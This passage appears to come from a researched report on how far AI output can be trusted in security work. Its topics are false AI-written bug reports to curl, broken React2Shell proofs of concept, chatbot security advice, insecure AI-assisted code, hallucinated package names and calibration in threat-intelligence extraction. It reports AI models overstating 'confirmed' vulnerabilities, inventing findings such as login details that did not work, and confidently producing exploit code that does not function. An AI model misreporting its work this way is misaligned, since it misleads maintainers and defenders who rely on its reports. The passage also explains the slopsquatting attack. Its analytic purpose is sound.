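Stenberg's figures from July 2025 give a rough idea of the cost. Each report occupied three or four people, for between half an hour and three hours each, so the total time per report, *h*, was between 1.5 and 12 hours. If a share *v* of reports describes real vulnerabilities, then

time per real vulnerability = h / v

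Stenberg estimated in his talk that the share of real reports had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30.

| Share of reports confirmed | Working time per real vulnerability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 9–72 hours |
| 1 in 20 | 30–240 hours |
| 1 in 30 | 45–360 hours |

The calculation assumes that true and false reports take the same time to check. Even the low end was a heavy load for the security team's seven members, most of whom did not work on curl full time. Stenberg wrote that some might have only three hours a week for the project, so one bad report could take up all the time a volunteer had for curl that week.

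The reports Stenberg could identify as AI-generated don't account for most of the fall in the share of genuine reports. In the first half of 2025, he classed about 20% of reports as "AI slop", a common term for careless machine-made content, and about 5% were genuine. Without the slop, the genuine share would have been 5 in 80, or about 6%, still far below one in six. Stenberg suspected AI had also produced many of the other bad reports, but he couldn't tell.

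He did learn to recognise a style. The reports were too polite, in perfect English and much too long, with three bullet points wherever possible. When he asked a question, the reply tended to be an apology for having misunderstood. He had ended up talking to a chatbot through a person who only passed messages along. Unlike the people in the Oxford trial, who lost correct answers during their conversations with chatbots, the people reporting to curl forwarded wrong answers without checking them. The checking was left to those with the knowledge to do it, who were not paid for it.

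### After the rewards ended

To reduce false reports, Stenberg added a question about AI use to the submission form, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four honest answers. Bans didn't work well because a banned user could open a new account the next day. Publicly shaming the senders helped a little. In January 2026 the project announced that it was ending its reward programme.

The reports changed from March onward. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* that invented flaws had almost disappeared by spring. In April he put the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15–16%, slightly above its 2024 level, and many more of the remaining reports than before described a real bug of some kind.

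Ending the rewards probably removed some of the worst reports, but it doesn't easily explain why the others became so much better or why their number rose. The project also moved its reporting system to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and then back to HackerOne, its previous platform, which makes the causes harder to separate. But in an informal poll, maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. Since those projects didn't all change their rules at once, the most likely explanation is better models and better tools built on them.

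Nearly every report still reads as if AI helped write it. In 2025 that was a reason for suspicion, because the reports Stenberg recognised as AI-written were mostly worthless. Now good and bad reports share the style, so it no longer helps him tell them apart. A maintainer who kept using the old warning signs would reject reports of real vulnerabilities.

Better reports also meant more work. In early 2025, the project received two reports a week and 5% were genuine, which is about one real vulnerability every ten weeks. By May 2026, it was receiving more than one report a day, and with 15% of them genuine, it had about one real vulnerability to handle each week. The maintainers have to fix each one, describe it publicly and find the version that introduced it. They were so tired that they accepted no reports in July. Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that since 26 October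 they have handled less serious vulnerabilities in public, hoping that others will share the work.

### Five "confirmed" findings

The reports' remaining weakness is their assessment of how much a flaw matters. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company limited access to it. Someone with access ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code, and Stenberg received the report on 6 May.

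The report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of checking, the curl team confirmed one, which it rated as low severity. Three others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the team considered the fifth an ordinary bug.

According to the report's note on method, every finding had been checked again against the source code. Such a check can establish what the code does, but whether that behaviour is a vulnerability also depends on what the documentation promises and how people use the program. The report used the word "confirmed" without distinguishing between these questions, and it was wrong about the second four times out of five.

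Five findings are too few to estimate an error rate, since one success in five is compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 1% to 70%. A month later, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI and presumably using its models, spent a week on curl's code and listed 22 issues. By Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June, the project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability. This is weaker evidence than the Mythos result because the issues varied in severity and the engineer may not have presented all of them as vulnerabilities.

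Ignoring what AI tools find would still be a serious mistake. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic found a curl flaw using the company's new code scanner, which is presumably built on its models. Under rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. According to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026), it was only the third flaw since 2021 that the project rated as high severity. Tong's report included everything the curl team needed to trigger the flaw. The team confirmed it within hours and brought their next release forward by two weeks.

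Stenberg concluded in May that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that other experts thought the short list reflected the quality of curl's code. The code is unusually well tested, and other AI tools had already led to more than 200 repairs. But by 12 June the project had 18 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, and many of them were presumably in the code that Mythos had scanned. The scan evidently missed a good deal, which could be due to how little time someone spent on it as much as to the model's limits.

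In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg describes today's reports as typically accurate but far too wordy, often hundreds of lines long with the same explanation repeated several times. He adds that AI, like human reporters, is still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at judging severity. In one week in April, the project confirmed one of seven new reports, and Stenberg noted that recent reports often described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation.

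Reporters who misjudge a flaw's severity nearly always overstate it. Stenberg writes that it is "basically unheard of" for a reporter to understate a problem. Reporters had an obvious reason to exaggerate when a critical flaw could earn $10,000, but they have continued to do so since the payments ended. One cause may be that models try strange combinations of settings that no real application would use, then treat any unexpected result as a vulnerability. Overrating a flaw also creates work for people outside the project, because security teams around the world have to check and update their copies of curl after each new CVE.

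Stenberg now asks reporters to begin with a few sentences in their own words. He argues that anyone who can't write them doesn't understand the flaw well enough to report it. He also wants a small program that triggers the problem. Models have become good at writing such programs, which makes true reports quicker to confirm. But the HTTP/3 report also came with attack code, which looked convincing until someone examined it.

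### Tests that couldn't find React2Shell

React is a popular set of tools for building websites. On 3 December 2025 its developers disclosed CVE-2025-55182, or React2Shell, a flaw in a part of React that runs on servers. It received the maximum severity score of 10 because an attacker could use it to run commands on a server without logging in. Companies urgently needed to know which of their servers were at risk, and running a public proof of concept seemed a quick way to find out.

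Many of those programs did not work. Trend Micro's *CVE-2025-55182* counts about 145 public proofs of concept and reports that most did not trigger the flaw. By noon on 10 December, VulnCheck, which reviews such code by hand, had approved 128 programs from GitHub and blocked 127. Their results differ, perhaps because the two companies collected different programs or applied different standards. On either count, a defender who picked a program at random had at best about an even chance of getting a working test.

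The chances that a test program worked were much worse on the first day, and VulnCheck describes the first wave as almost entirely useless. Early on 4 December, a note on the information site *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* explained that many of the programs were not genuine. They worked only if a website's developer had deliberately exposed dangerous functions to visitors. A server that didn't expose those functions would pass such a test even if it had the real flaw.

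That afternoon a researcher known as maple3142 published a proof of concept, and Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) confirmed that it worked. By the next morning the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had added React2Shell to its list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting. A company that had wrongly cleared its servers on 3 December had less than two days to correct the mistake before it became dangerous.

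A broken test is hard to recognise because it finds nothing on a safe server, just as a working test would. It also finds nothing on a vulnerable server, so a defender who doesn't know whether the test works will probably be falsely reassured.

The effect is easy to calculate. Let *g* be the chance that a test works, and suppose that a working test always detects the flaw while a broken one never does. A negative result then changes the odds that the server is vulnerable as follows:

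odds after the test = odds before the test × (1 − g)

For a server that is as likely to be vulnerable as not:

| Chance that the test works | Chance that the server is vulnerable after a negative result |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |

If a test has an even chance of working, a server that passes it still has a one-in-three chance of being vulnerable. Passing a test from the first wave is almost no evidence that a server is safe. Running more tests helps only if they don't share the same fault, and Trend Micro notes that many of the published programs were copies.

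Defenders can guard against this by first running the test on a server they know is vulnerable, a step scientists call a positive control. One of the programs that Trend Micro validated included a server for this purpose. Trend Micro also warns that many fake tools steal passwords and keys.

False alarms also occurred. The *React2Shell* site pointed out that some hosting companies had already blocked the attack for their customers, so a scanner could flag a protected server. It advised anyone in doubt to install the update, which made the test result irrelevant.

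### From a broken test to a missed attack

A broken proof of concept can also mislead a company that never runs it on its own servers. *The PoC Pollution Problem* (h0wdy and hrbrmstr, 2025) explains how this happens at GreyNoise, which monitors attacks across the internet. When a new vulnerability becomes public, detection engineers look for a proof of concept, study the network traffic it produces and write a rule that flags similar traffic. Customers' security systems then apply the rule automatically.

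If the proof of concept sends its request to the wrong address on the server, a detection rule based on it will watch that address and miss real attacks, which use the right one. The company is then worse off than with no rule, because its staff believe they would notice an attack. The rule may also flag harmless traffic. The HTTP/3 report to curl included a ready-made detection rule for an attack that didn't exist.

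h0wdy and hrbrmstr imagine five proofs of concept that all use the same wrong address. Their agreement looks like confirmation, but it means little if their authors copied one another or asked similar models.

h0wdy describes two real examples from the same few days in July 2025. One involved a pair of flaws in a Cisco product. Proofs of concept on GitHub used a different address from the one in the original researchers' account, and their requests looked different too. h0wdy was suspicious and checked with researchers at VulnCheck. Without their help, h0wdy writes, the question could have taken a whole day.

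The other example came from GreyNoise's own traffic data, so someone had tried to use the code. The request targeted a different Cisco product and contained a comment naming the CVE it was supposed to exploit, which is an odd thing for an attacker to include. Horizon3, which had published the original analysis of that flaw, confirmed that the attack wouldn't work. The address in the request appeared in Horizon3's analysis, but only in a sample of the product's code. A detection rule based on this request would have flagged the harmless attempt and could have missed attacks that worked.

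h0wdy spotted the problem both times, so neither example shows a faulty rule letting a real attack through. The danger follows clearly from how engineers write these rules, but the article doesn't measure how often it happens. It recommends comparing several independent proofs of concept, testing them quickly on vulnerable systems and, where possible, starting from traffic recorded during real attacks.

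### How much of it AI wrote

VulnCheck calls the first React2Shell exploits AI-generated, and h0wdy and hrbrmstr blame AI for the large volume of broken code in general. The evidence that AI wrote the code is mostly circumstantial. h0wdy and hrbrmstr list warning signs such as inconsistent coding styles, vague variable names next to very specific comments, and excellent documentation for code that doesn't work. A person who hurriedly combined code from several sources could leave some of the same signs, and the article doesn't report how often h0wdy and hrbrmstr identify AI correctly.

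People also had good reasons to get React2Shell wrong without AI. The developers' patch was about 700 lines long and mixed the fix with many unrelated changes, according to the security company Miggo. Researchers tried to work out the flaw from those changes, and many across the industry followed misleading clues. A model working from the same code could have done so too. Until the afternoon of 4 December, neither people nor models had a reliable public example to copy, so the best reply to a request for a test would have been that no trustworthy one was available. A model that instead produces a neat, well-documented program makes the same mistake as one that picks an option when an exam question has no right answer.

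The evidence that AI wrote the reports is stronger at curl, at least for recent ones. Stenberg judges partly by style, but he has also noticed that different people now submit very detailed reports that duplicate one another, which he argues couldn't happen if each person had written their own. These are mostly good reports, so signs that AI wrote a report don't suggest that it is wrong.

### The skill of current models

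Attackers have also received overstated results. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

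Models have become much more capable since then. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of tests that includes finding unknown flaws in real systems, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "elite". On a separate set of 22 smaller, well-defined tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 at least once.

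A model passes tests like these only if its attack works, so sounding competent doesn't help. Developers can also use such automatic checks in training. No program can decide as clearly whether a defect in curl deserves a CVE number, which may be why the Mythos report described about twenty ordinary bugs well but was wrong about four of its five "confirmed" vulnerabilities.

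## Security advice for ordinary users and programmers

The curl maintainers could reject false reports because they knew their own code. Someone who asks a chatbot whether an email is a scam usually has no such knowledge, and a programmer who asks for a login page may know how to make it work but not how to make it secure. Bad security advice can also take years to cause trouble, because an insecure login page may work normally until someone attacks it.

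### What chatbots tell ordinary users

In *Assessment of LLM Responses to End-user Security Questions*, Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 900 questions about passwords, scams, antivirus software and similar subjects. Most came from the help pages of more than 50 organisations, such as government agencies and security companies. The researchers compared the answers with official guidance and judged 73% fully accurate and 68% thorough. Only 415 answers (46%) were accurate, thorough, relevant and direct.

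The team then gave Llama 3 and Gemini questions that GPT-4 had answered badly, and found the same kinds of mistakes. The three models therefore had faults in common, but the test did not measure how often Llama 3 and Gemini would make these mistakes on ordinary questions.

Some of the advice was out of date. All three models told people to change their passwords regularly, which the US standards agency NIST no longer recommends unless there has been a breach. Other advice was wrong. Llama 3 said that "https" and a lock icon show that a website is secure and legitimate, but they mainly show that the connection is encrypted, and scammers can encrypt their sites' connections too. In 2019, an industry group found HTTPS in 58% of the links in phishing emails. Some answers left out an essential step, such as changing every password stored in a password manager after someone steals the master password.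 Gemini sometimes gave no answer, even to the harmless question of whether attackers can guess a password by brute force.

The team counted 169 cases of incorrect or incomplete instructions for using software, the most common fault in the content of the answers. Gemini, for example, told Safari users to select a "Preferences" option that Apple had removed.

Ordinary readers could treat padding at the start of an answer, such as a definition of the product they just named, as a weak sign that something else is wrong with it. Prakash and colleagues, who suggest this sign, found faults in the content of more than 58% of these indirect answers, but their totals imply that 44% of the direct answers had them too. Using padding to separate good answers from bad gives an AUC of about 0.54, hardly better than chance.

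### Newer models

Two studies from June 2026 tested newer models on questions from real people. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 270 requests for advice from a public collection of chatbot conversations and put each one to five models ten times. Three language models scored the answers out of 10, using checklists that the researchers had reviewed. The table counts a question as well answered if its average score was at least 7, labelled "good but improvable" on the scale, and as consistently answered if the ten answers mostly supported one another.

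| Model | Questions answered well | Questions answered consistently |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 94.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 92.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 77% | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47% | 97.4% |

The best models have almost certainly improved since 2024, but these figures don't show by how much, because the questions were different, "good but improvable" is a lower standard than faultless, and the top three models could search the web. Some of the remaining errors are subtler. For example, two of Claude's answers about whether HTTPS makes a site safe differed on whether it confirms that the site controls its domain name. Llama 4 made cruder mistakes, and once misread "dox", which means to publish someone's private details, as the antibiotic doxycycline.

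Asking a question twice can reveal errors, and it helped with the factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used. It would have done little for Llama 4's users. The model gave less than good answers to 53% of the questions but inconsistent answers to only 2.6%, so its answers agreed with one another on at least 95% of the questions it didn't answer well.

The other study is less encouraging. For *HelpBench*, Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026) rewrote 450 requests for help from Reddit and had security experts list what a good answer to each should and shouldn't include. Eighteen models averaged 82% of the available points, but 14% of their answers scored below 65%. Even the best model, GPT-5.0, scored below 65% on 7% of its answers. Newer versions of the same model scored between three points lower and two points higher than older ones, except for Qwen, which gained 16 points.

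Some of the low-scoring answers could have put people in danger. Asked how to hide from an abuser, one model suggested wearing a disguise to a shop because "abusers rarely go to stores midday". Most models explained how to remove spyware without warning that its sudden disappearance could provoke a violent partner. When someone wanted to move a file into an encrypted vault, the models correctly explained what a vault does but did not mention that copying a file into it leaves the original exposed on the disk.

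### Programmers with an AI assistant

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, most of them students, five short security-related programming tasks. They randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model, and 14 to work without one. Both groups could search the web.

| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
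|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

In the database task, 36% of the AI group and 7% of the others left their code open to SQL injection. Their code inserted the student's name directly into a database command, so an attacker could enter a command instead of a name.

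On every task, the AI group rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the other group rated theirs. Within the AI group, people whose answers were insecure trusted the assistant more. On the folder task, their trust averaged 4.0, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers, although there were only about four of the latter.

This study does not prove that AI assistants make code less secure, though it is often cited as proof. The comparison group had only 14 people, so each one accounts for about seven percentage points. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for people's backgrounds, the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

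Later studies mostly contradict Perry's finding about the code. The largest, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026), had 159 developers build a small website with user accounts, using the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. The researchers checked each working website for five common flaws. On average, developers avoided 1.81 of the five without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, but the differences were not statistically significant. Two smaller studies that Jost and colleagues describe, both of programming in C, also found little or no harm from AI, and one found a benefit on the harder task. C was also the only language in which Perry's AI group did about as well as the group without AI.

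Gemini seems to have helped with some flaws much more than others:

| Flaw | Websites affected, no AI | Websites affected, with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 19% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 10.5% |
| Running code that a visitor typed in | 79% | 75.5% |
| Failing to check input properly | 83% | 84% |
| Accepting forged requests from other sites | 96% | 94.5% |

Judging by developers' own accounts, one reason may be that an assistant is most useful for problems its user already knows to raise. Nineteen mentioned taking steps against SQL injection, but only four mentioned forged requests, the most common flaw. One developer wrote that Gemini's first answers would have stored passwords as plain text, which is dangerous if anyone steals the database. Another trusted Gemini's code *because* they didn't know enough about security to judge it.

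Developers in all three groups overestimated the security of their websites. On average, they rated it between 5.2 and 5.5 out of 7, though a typical website had about three of the five flaws. Those with Gemini were only slightly more confident than those without it, so most of the overconfidence in this study did not come from AI.

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) describes a similar result with 44 professional developers, who each programmed with and without GitHub's Copilot assistant. Their code worked more often when they used Copilot, especially on harder tasks. None of them wrote a fully secure solution with or without it, even though they knew the researchers would assess security, and many didn't realise their code was insecure. Asking Copilot specifically about security sometimes produced safer code, but few developers did this.

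*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a smaller study that observed 15 engineers at work, also found that assistants left out protections unless someone asked for them. The engineers tended to think about security when reviewing code rather than when writing it. This makes careful review more important, but a reviewer who didn't know to ask for a protection may not notice that it's missing.

Tests of the code alone have shown some progress. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that the share of Copilot's suggestions that were insecure fell from 36.5% to 27.3% in a 2023 repeat of an earlier test. That result is now very old, and models that can find serious flaws in curl clearly have far more security knowledge than Copilot had then. When such a model still writes a login page with a well-known flaw, a more likely cause than missing knowledge is that the user asked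 for a page that works and the conversation never covered attackers.

### Packages that don't exist

Programmers usually install some ready-made code, in the form of packages, from public registries such as PyPI (for the language Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, much as they make up medical references.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they recommended, and open models invented 21.7%. Nesbitt (2025), in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, reports an overall rate of 19.7%, with 205,474 different invented names.

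Many of the false names recurred. According to the security company Socket, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced a false name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never did.

An attacker can exploit the names that recur by registering them. Suppose a model gives the same false name in a share *r* of its answers to some question. An attacker who asks the question *k* times will see the name at least once with probability

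1 − (1 − r)^k

and if *n* programmers later ask the same question, about *n* × *r* of them will get the name. With *r* at 0.3, ten attempts reveal the name 97% of the time, and 300 of the next 1,000 programmers will receive it. With *r* at 0.001, ten attempts reveal it 1% of the time, and only one programmer in 1,000 will receive it. The attacker uploads a harmful package under a common false name and waits. Registration is free, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews a first upload.

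Nesbitt and Seth Larson named this attack "slopsquatting" in April 2025, but the researcher Bar Lanyado had already shown that it could work. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes how Lanyado registered a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, though some of these may have come from automated systems.

Programmers who look up a package in the registry before installing it can catch a name that a language model invented, as long as nobody has registered it. If an attacker has registered the name, it will pass this check, as Spracklen and colleagues warn. Programmers should therefore also check who published the package and when. If it first appeared after the model's training ended, the model can't have learned about it in training, so the match between the name and the package is suspicious.

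### Whether the rate has fallen

The rate at which models name nonexistent software packages has fallen a great deal for the best open models, but apparently not for commercial ones. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models on Spracklen's prompts in April 2026. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The open model DeepSeek V3.2 had a rate of 4.8%, far below the 21.7% average for open models in 2024.

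The small drop in the commercial figures from the 5.2% of 2024 may not be real, because the method changed. Churilov first used Spracklen's lists of real packages and got 4.6% to 6.1%. The lower figures come from a November recount that checked the live registries and removed names that were correct after all, such as those of packages newer than the lists. The 2024 figure had no such recount.

Small open models still often invent software packages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended did not exist. Giving the models relevant information first reduced this to 11.5%.

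All five models Churilov tested made up the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' products. Few people seem to have tried this so far. Of 2,282 made-up names, 25 became real packages within about six months, and at least one of those contained malware. Some of the others may have been registered by researchers or by people trying to keep attackers from using the name. The models also recommended at least 23 packages that the registries had already removed as malicious.

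There appears to be no comparable figure for coding agents, which install packages and run code themselves. An agent that tries to install a package nobody has registered gets an error and can choose another, so fewer false names should remain in its finished code. But if an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds, and the agent may run the harmful code before a person sees the name.

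### How soon a mistake shows

| Mistake | First sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| The code fails to load a library it needs | An error message when it runs |
| Nobody has registered the recommended package | The installation fails |
| The menu in the instructions no longer exists | The user can't find it |
| An attacker has registered the recommended package | None, until someone notices the malware |
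| The login page allows SQL injection | None, until someone reviews or attacks it |
| The original file is still on the disk | None, until someone finds it |

In Perry's study, participant 1008 asked the assistant for code to sign a message and got an answer with both a visible mistake and a hidden one. The code didn't run because a line that loads a library was missing. The error message made this clear, and the participant fixed it. They then wrote tests, saw the code pass and submitted it, but the code still had a security flaw that those tests couldn't have revealed.

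Code that works is not necessarily more likely to be secure. In the database task, the published percentages imply that 17 people in the AI group wrote working code, and that 8 of their solutions were secure. Of the 7 solutions that didn't work but could still be rated for security, 4 were secure. These samples are very small, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

Programmers nevertheless learn how far to trust an assistant mainly from the mistakes they can see. As models improve, their code fails less often, and a programmer who has watched a hundred suggestions run correctly has good evidence that the next one will run too. Treating this as evidence that the code is secure is risky. Copilot helped the 44 professionals write working code but did not get any of them to a fully secure solution.

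Programmers can find some hidden mistakes by testing for them. For example, typing a database command into the name field of a test website can show whether the site runs it. Automatic scanners look for many known flaws, and a model can write an attack to try on a test copy, though someone has to think to ask for one. Ordinary users have fewer options. The person with the vault could search the disk for the original file, but only if they suspected it was still there.

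## Model confidence in threat intelligence reports

When a security company investigates an attack, it often publishes a report on who carried it out, when it began, how the attackers got in and which vulnerabilities they used. These reports are an important source of threat intelligence, the information about attackers and their methods that defenders use. An analyst at a bank might read one to decide which software to update first. New reports and vulnerabilities appear faster than analysts can read about them, so researchers have tried using language models to extract the names, dates and CVE numbers into a database.

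Software that filters a model's findings usually has no correct answers to check them against, so the model's confidence is an obvious criterion. *When to Trust the Map* (2026) describes a system that filters findings about vulnerabilities in cars this way. It accepts findings with confidence above a high threshold, sends those in the middle range to an analyst and puts the rest on hold. In one mode, accepted findings enter the vulnerability register without further review.

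### How a wrong attribution gets through

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a model reads a report and names the hacking group K3chang as the attacker with a confidence of 0.90. The model also lists the vulnerability CVE-2014-6321 with a confidence of 0.20.

Suppose the software keeps everything with a confidence score above 0.80, and suppose K3chang wasn't the attacker. The report mentioned the group only because it had once used a similar trick, but the attribution scored 0.90, so the software records the attack as K3chang's. Analysts who later consult the database find this attribution alongside correct ones, so they prepare for K3chang's usual methods and update the programs it usually attacks. The same rule discards the vulnerability, so the company may leave it unrepaired even if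 the real attackers used it.

Nobody in this example reads any prose, so the finding looks reliable because of its confidence score, not fluent writing. The harm depends on how often findings scored 0.90 are right. If nine in ten are right, the company can plan for the errors, but if only half are, its database is filling up with errors that nobody will check.

A good confidence score can help people decide which of a model's answers to review. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a study from outside security, tested a small program trained to score a model's answers. The program accepted 62% of the answers, and 95% of those were right. Of the answers it left for people to review, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers. No threshold on the model's own rating of its answers gave the accuracy the researchers wanted.

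### Real reports instead of short extracts

In three earlier studies that Mezzi and colleagues list, 83% to 89% of the threat intelligence that language models extracted was correct, but the models read only sentences or paragraphs averaging 18 to 106 words. Mezzi and colleagues tested three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2) on 350 real reports averaging 3,009 words.

| What the models extracted | Share of their findings that were right | Share of the true items they found |
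|---|---|---|
| Attacking group | 87–89% | 87–89% |
| Group and start date of the attack | 72–77% | 72–77% |
| Vulnerabilities exploited | 67–72% | 87–90% |
| Attack method | 53–68% | 74–83% |

Even the best models missed 10% of the exploited vulnerabilities, and about 30% of the vulnerabilities they listed were not part of the attack. Long reports contain a lot of background, such as the same group's other attacks, which is easy to confuse with the attack in question. But the comparison with earlier studies doesn't isolate the effect of length, because those studies also used different texts and tasks.

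Mezzi and colleagues write that adding worked examples to the prompt did not significantly improve the results, though it helped a little with vulnerabilities. With examples, the share of vulnerabilities that GPT-4o found rose from 87% to 92%, and the share of its findings that were right rose from 67% to 74%.

The models did far worse from memory. Given a group's name and description and asked which vulnerabilities it had used, GPT-4o recalled 6%, Gemini 13% and Mistral 17%. Between 79% and 90% of the vulnerabilities they named were wrong. The theory of Kalai and colleagues would predict this, because a CVE number is as arbitrary as a birthday. Gemini and Mistral also correctly classified only 2% of the groups as criminals, state actors or spies, which is much worse than guessing. This probably has a different cause. Gemini's score rose to 54% with examples in the prompt, so it had probably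 misunderstood the labels.

The team also asked each question ten times, with settings meant to make the answers as repeatable as possible, but the answers still differed. The ranges it calculated for the models' average scores were at most two percentage points wide for extraction and six for recall from memory. Those differences are small, but two runs can earn the same score with different mistakes, so a company that ran the same report twice might get two different lists of software to update.

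### Was GPT-4o overconfident?

The paper describes language models as overconfident, but its evidence on confidence comes only from GPT-4o, the only one of the three models that provided token probabilities. For each kind of finding, the team multiplied the probabilities of the tokens GPT-4o had written and compared the product with whether the finding was right. They repeated this after fine-tuning the model (training it further on examples of the task).

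| GPT-4o's task | Findings right | ECE | Findings right after fine-tuning | ECE after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the group in a report | 87% | 0.16 | 68% | 0.25 |
| List the vulnerabilities in a report | 67% | 0.28 | 71% | 0.18 |
| Recall a group's vulnerabilities | 10% | 0.15 | 0% | 0.91 |
| Recall a group's attack methods | 37% | 0.47 | 100% | 0.87 |

Most of these calibration errors are large, but ECE alone doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low, and the paper doesn't report which it was. Accuracy narrows the possibilities, because average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE:

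accuracy − ECE ≤ average confidence ≤ accuracy + ECE

For vulnerabilities in reports, this puts GPT-4o's average confidence between 39% and 95%, so it could have been too high or too low. For group names, overconfidence can't explain the whole error, because 87% plus 16 points is more than 100%.

Before fine-tuning, average confidence was at most 25% for vulnerabilities recalled from memory. GPT-4o was nearly always wrong about these, so its low token probabilities were appropriate. A filter that removed answers with confidence below 0.80 would have discarded more than two-thirds of them.

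Fine-tuning seems to have removed that warning. If none of the vulnerabilities the model recalled afterwards were right, its ECE of 0.91 equals its average confidence, 91%. This is the paper's one clear case of overconfidence, and a serious one. The result for attack methods is harder to interpret. Every method the fine-tuned model named was right, but it named only 9% of the true ones. The ECE of 0.87 would then mean that the model had far too little confidence, unless the team also counted the missing methods as errors.

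These figures also have problems. The fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Mistral have identical accuracy scores in all nine categories, which looks like a copying mistake. The Brier score for the recalled vulnerabilities after fine-tuning is 0.98, but if every answer was wrong and confidence averaged 0.91, the score could not exceed 0.91, because it would be the average of the squared confidence values. The confidence analysis may have counted right answers differently from the accuracy tables, in which case the ranges above would shift. Still, an ECE of 0.91 is hard to explain without overconfidence. Underconfidence could produce that figure only if GPT-4o were right more than 90% of the time, and no model in the study got above 24% on this task.

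Multiplying token probabilities also makes confidence depend on length. If a CVE number takes eight tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 98%, the confidence for the whole number is 85%. For a list of three such numbers, it falls to 62%, even though the confidence for each number is still 85%.

Mezzi and colleagues did not ask GPT-4o how sure it was, so their results don't cover its stated confidence. They also don't report discrimination, which is how well confidence scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Discrimination matters most for a filter, because a company could correct badly scaled scores afterwards, as Byun and colleagues did with medical images.

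### Predicting how other AI systems will do

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report much better calibration in *Scalable Delphi*. They want to use language models in place of panels of human experts, who can take months to estimate a risk such as the chance that a ransomware attack succeeds. Nobody can observe the true value of such a risk, so they first had the models estimate how often AI agents succeed on three security benchmarks, which can be checked.

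Researchers removed one agent's result, showed a language model the other agents' results with descriptions of each, and asked it for the missing success rate. They had five copies of the model answer, each playing a different kind of expert, and averaged the answers. One copy rated GPT-4o weaker than an agent with a 60% success rate and stronger than one with 22.5%, and estimated about 30%.

GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. Their individual predictions were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 points. Guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

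This doesn't contradict the results for GPT-4o, because the tasks are very different. Lorenz and Fritz's models were given close comparisons and estimated how often *another* system succeeds. Filtering threat intelligence requires estimating the chance that one of the model's own findings is right. A model could predict that an agent solves 30% of its tasks without being able to identify which of its own answers are wrong.

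The good results also depended on the evidence the models were given. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the predictions on two of the three benchmarks were negatively correlated with the truth. When they asked the models for success rates on one benchmark from memory, the errors rose from under 5 points to 18.9 for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1. Mezzi and colleagues found a similar difference between answering from a report and answering from memory about a threat group's history.

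The models also gave a range around each estimate, which is closer to stating how confident they were in their answers. These ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The researchers warn against treating them as proper confidence intervals.

### Newer models on the same reports

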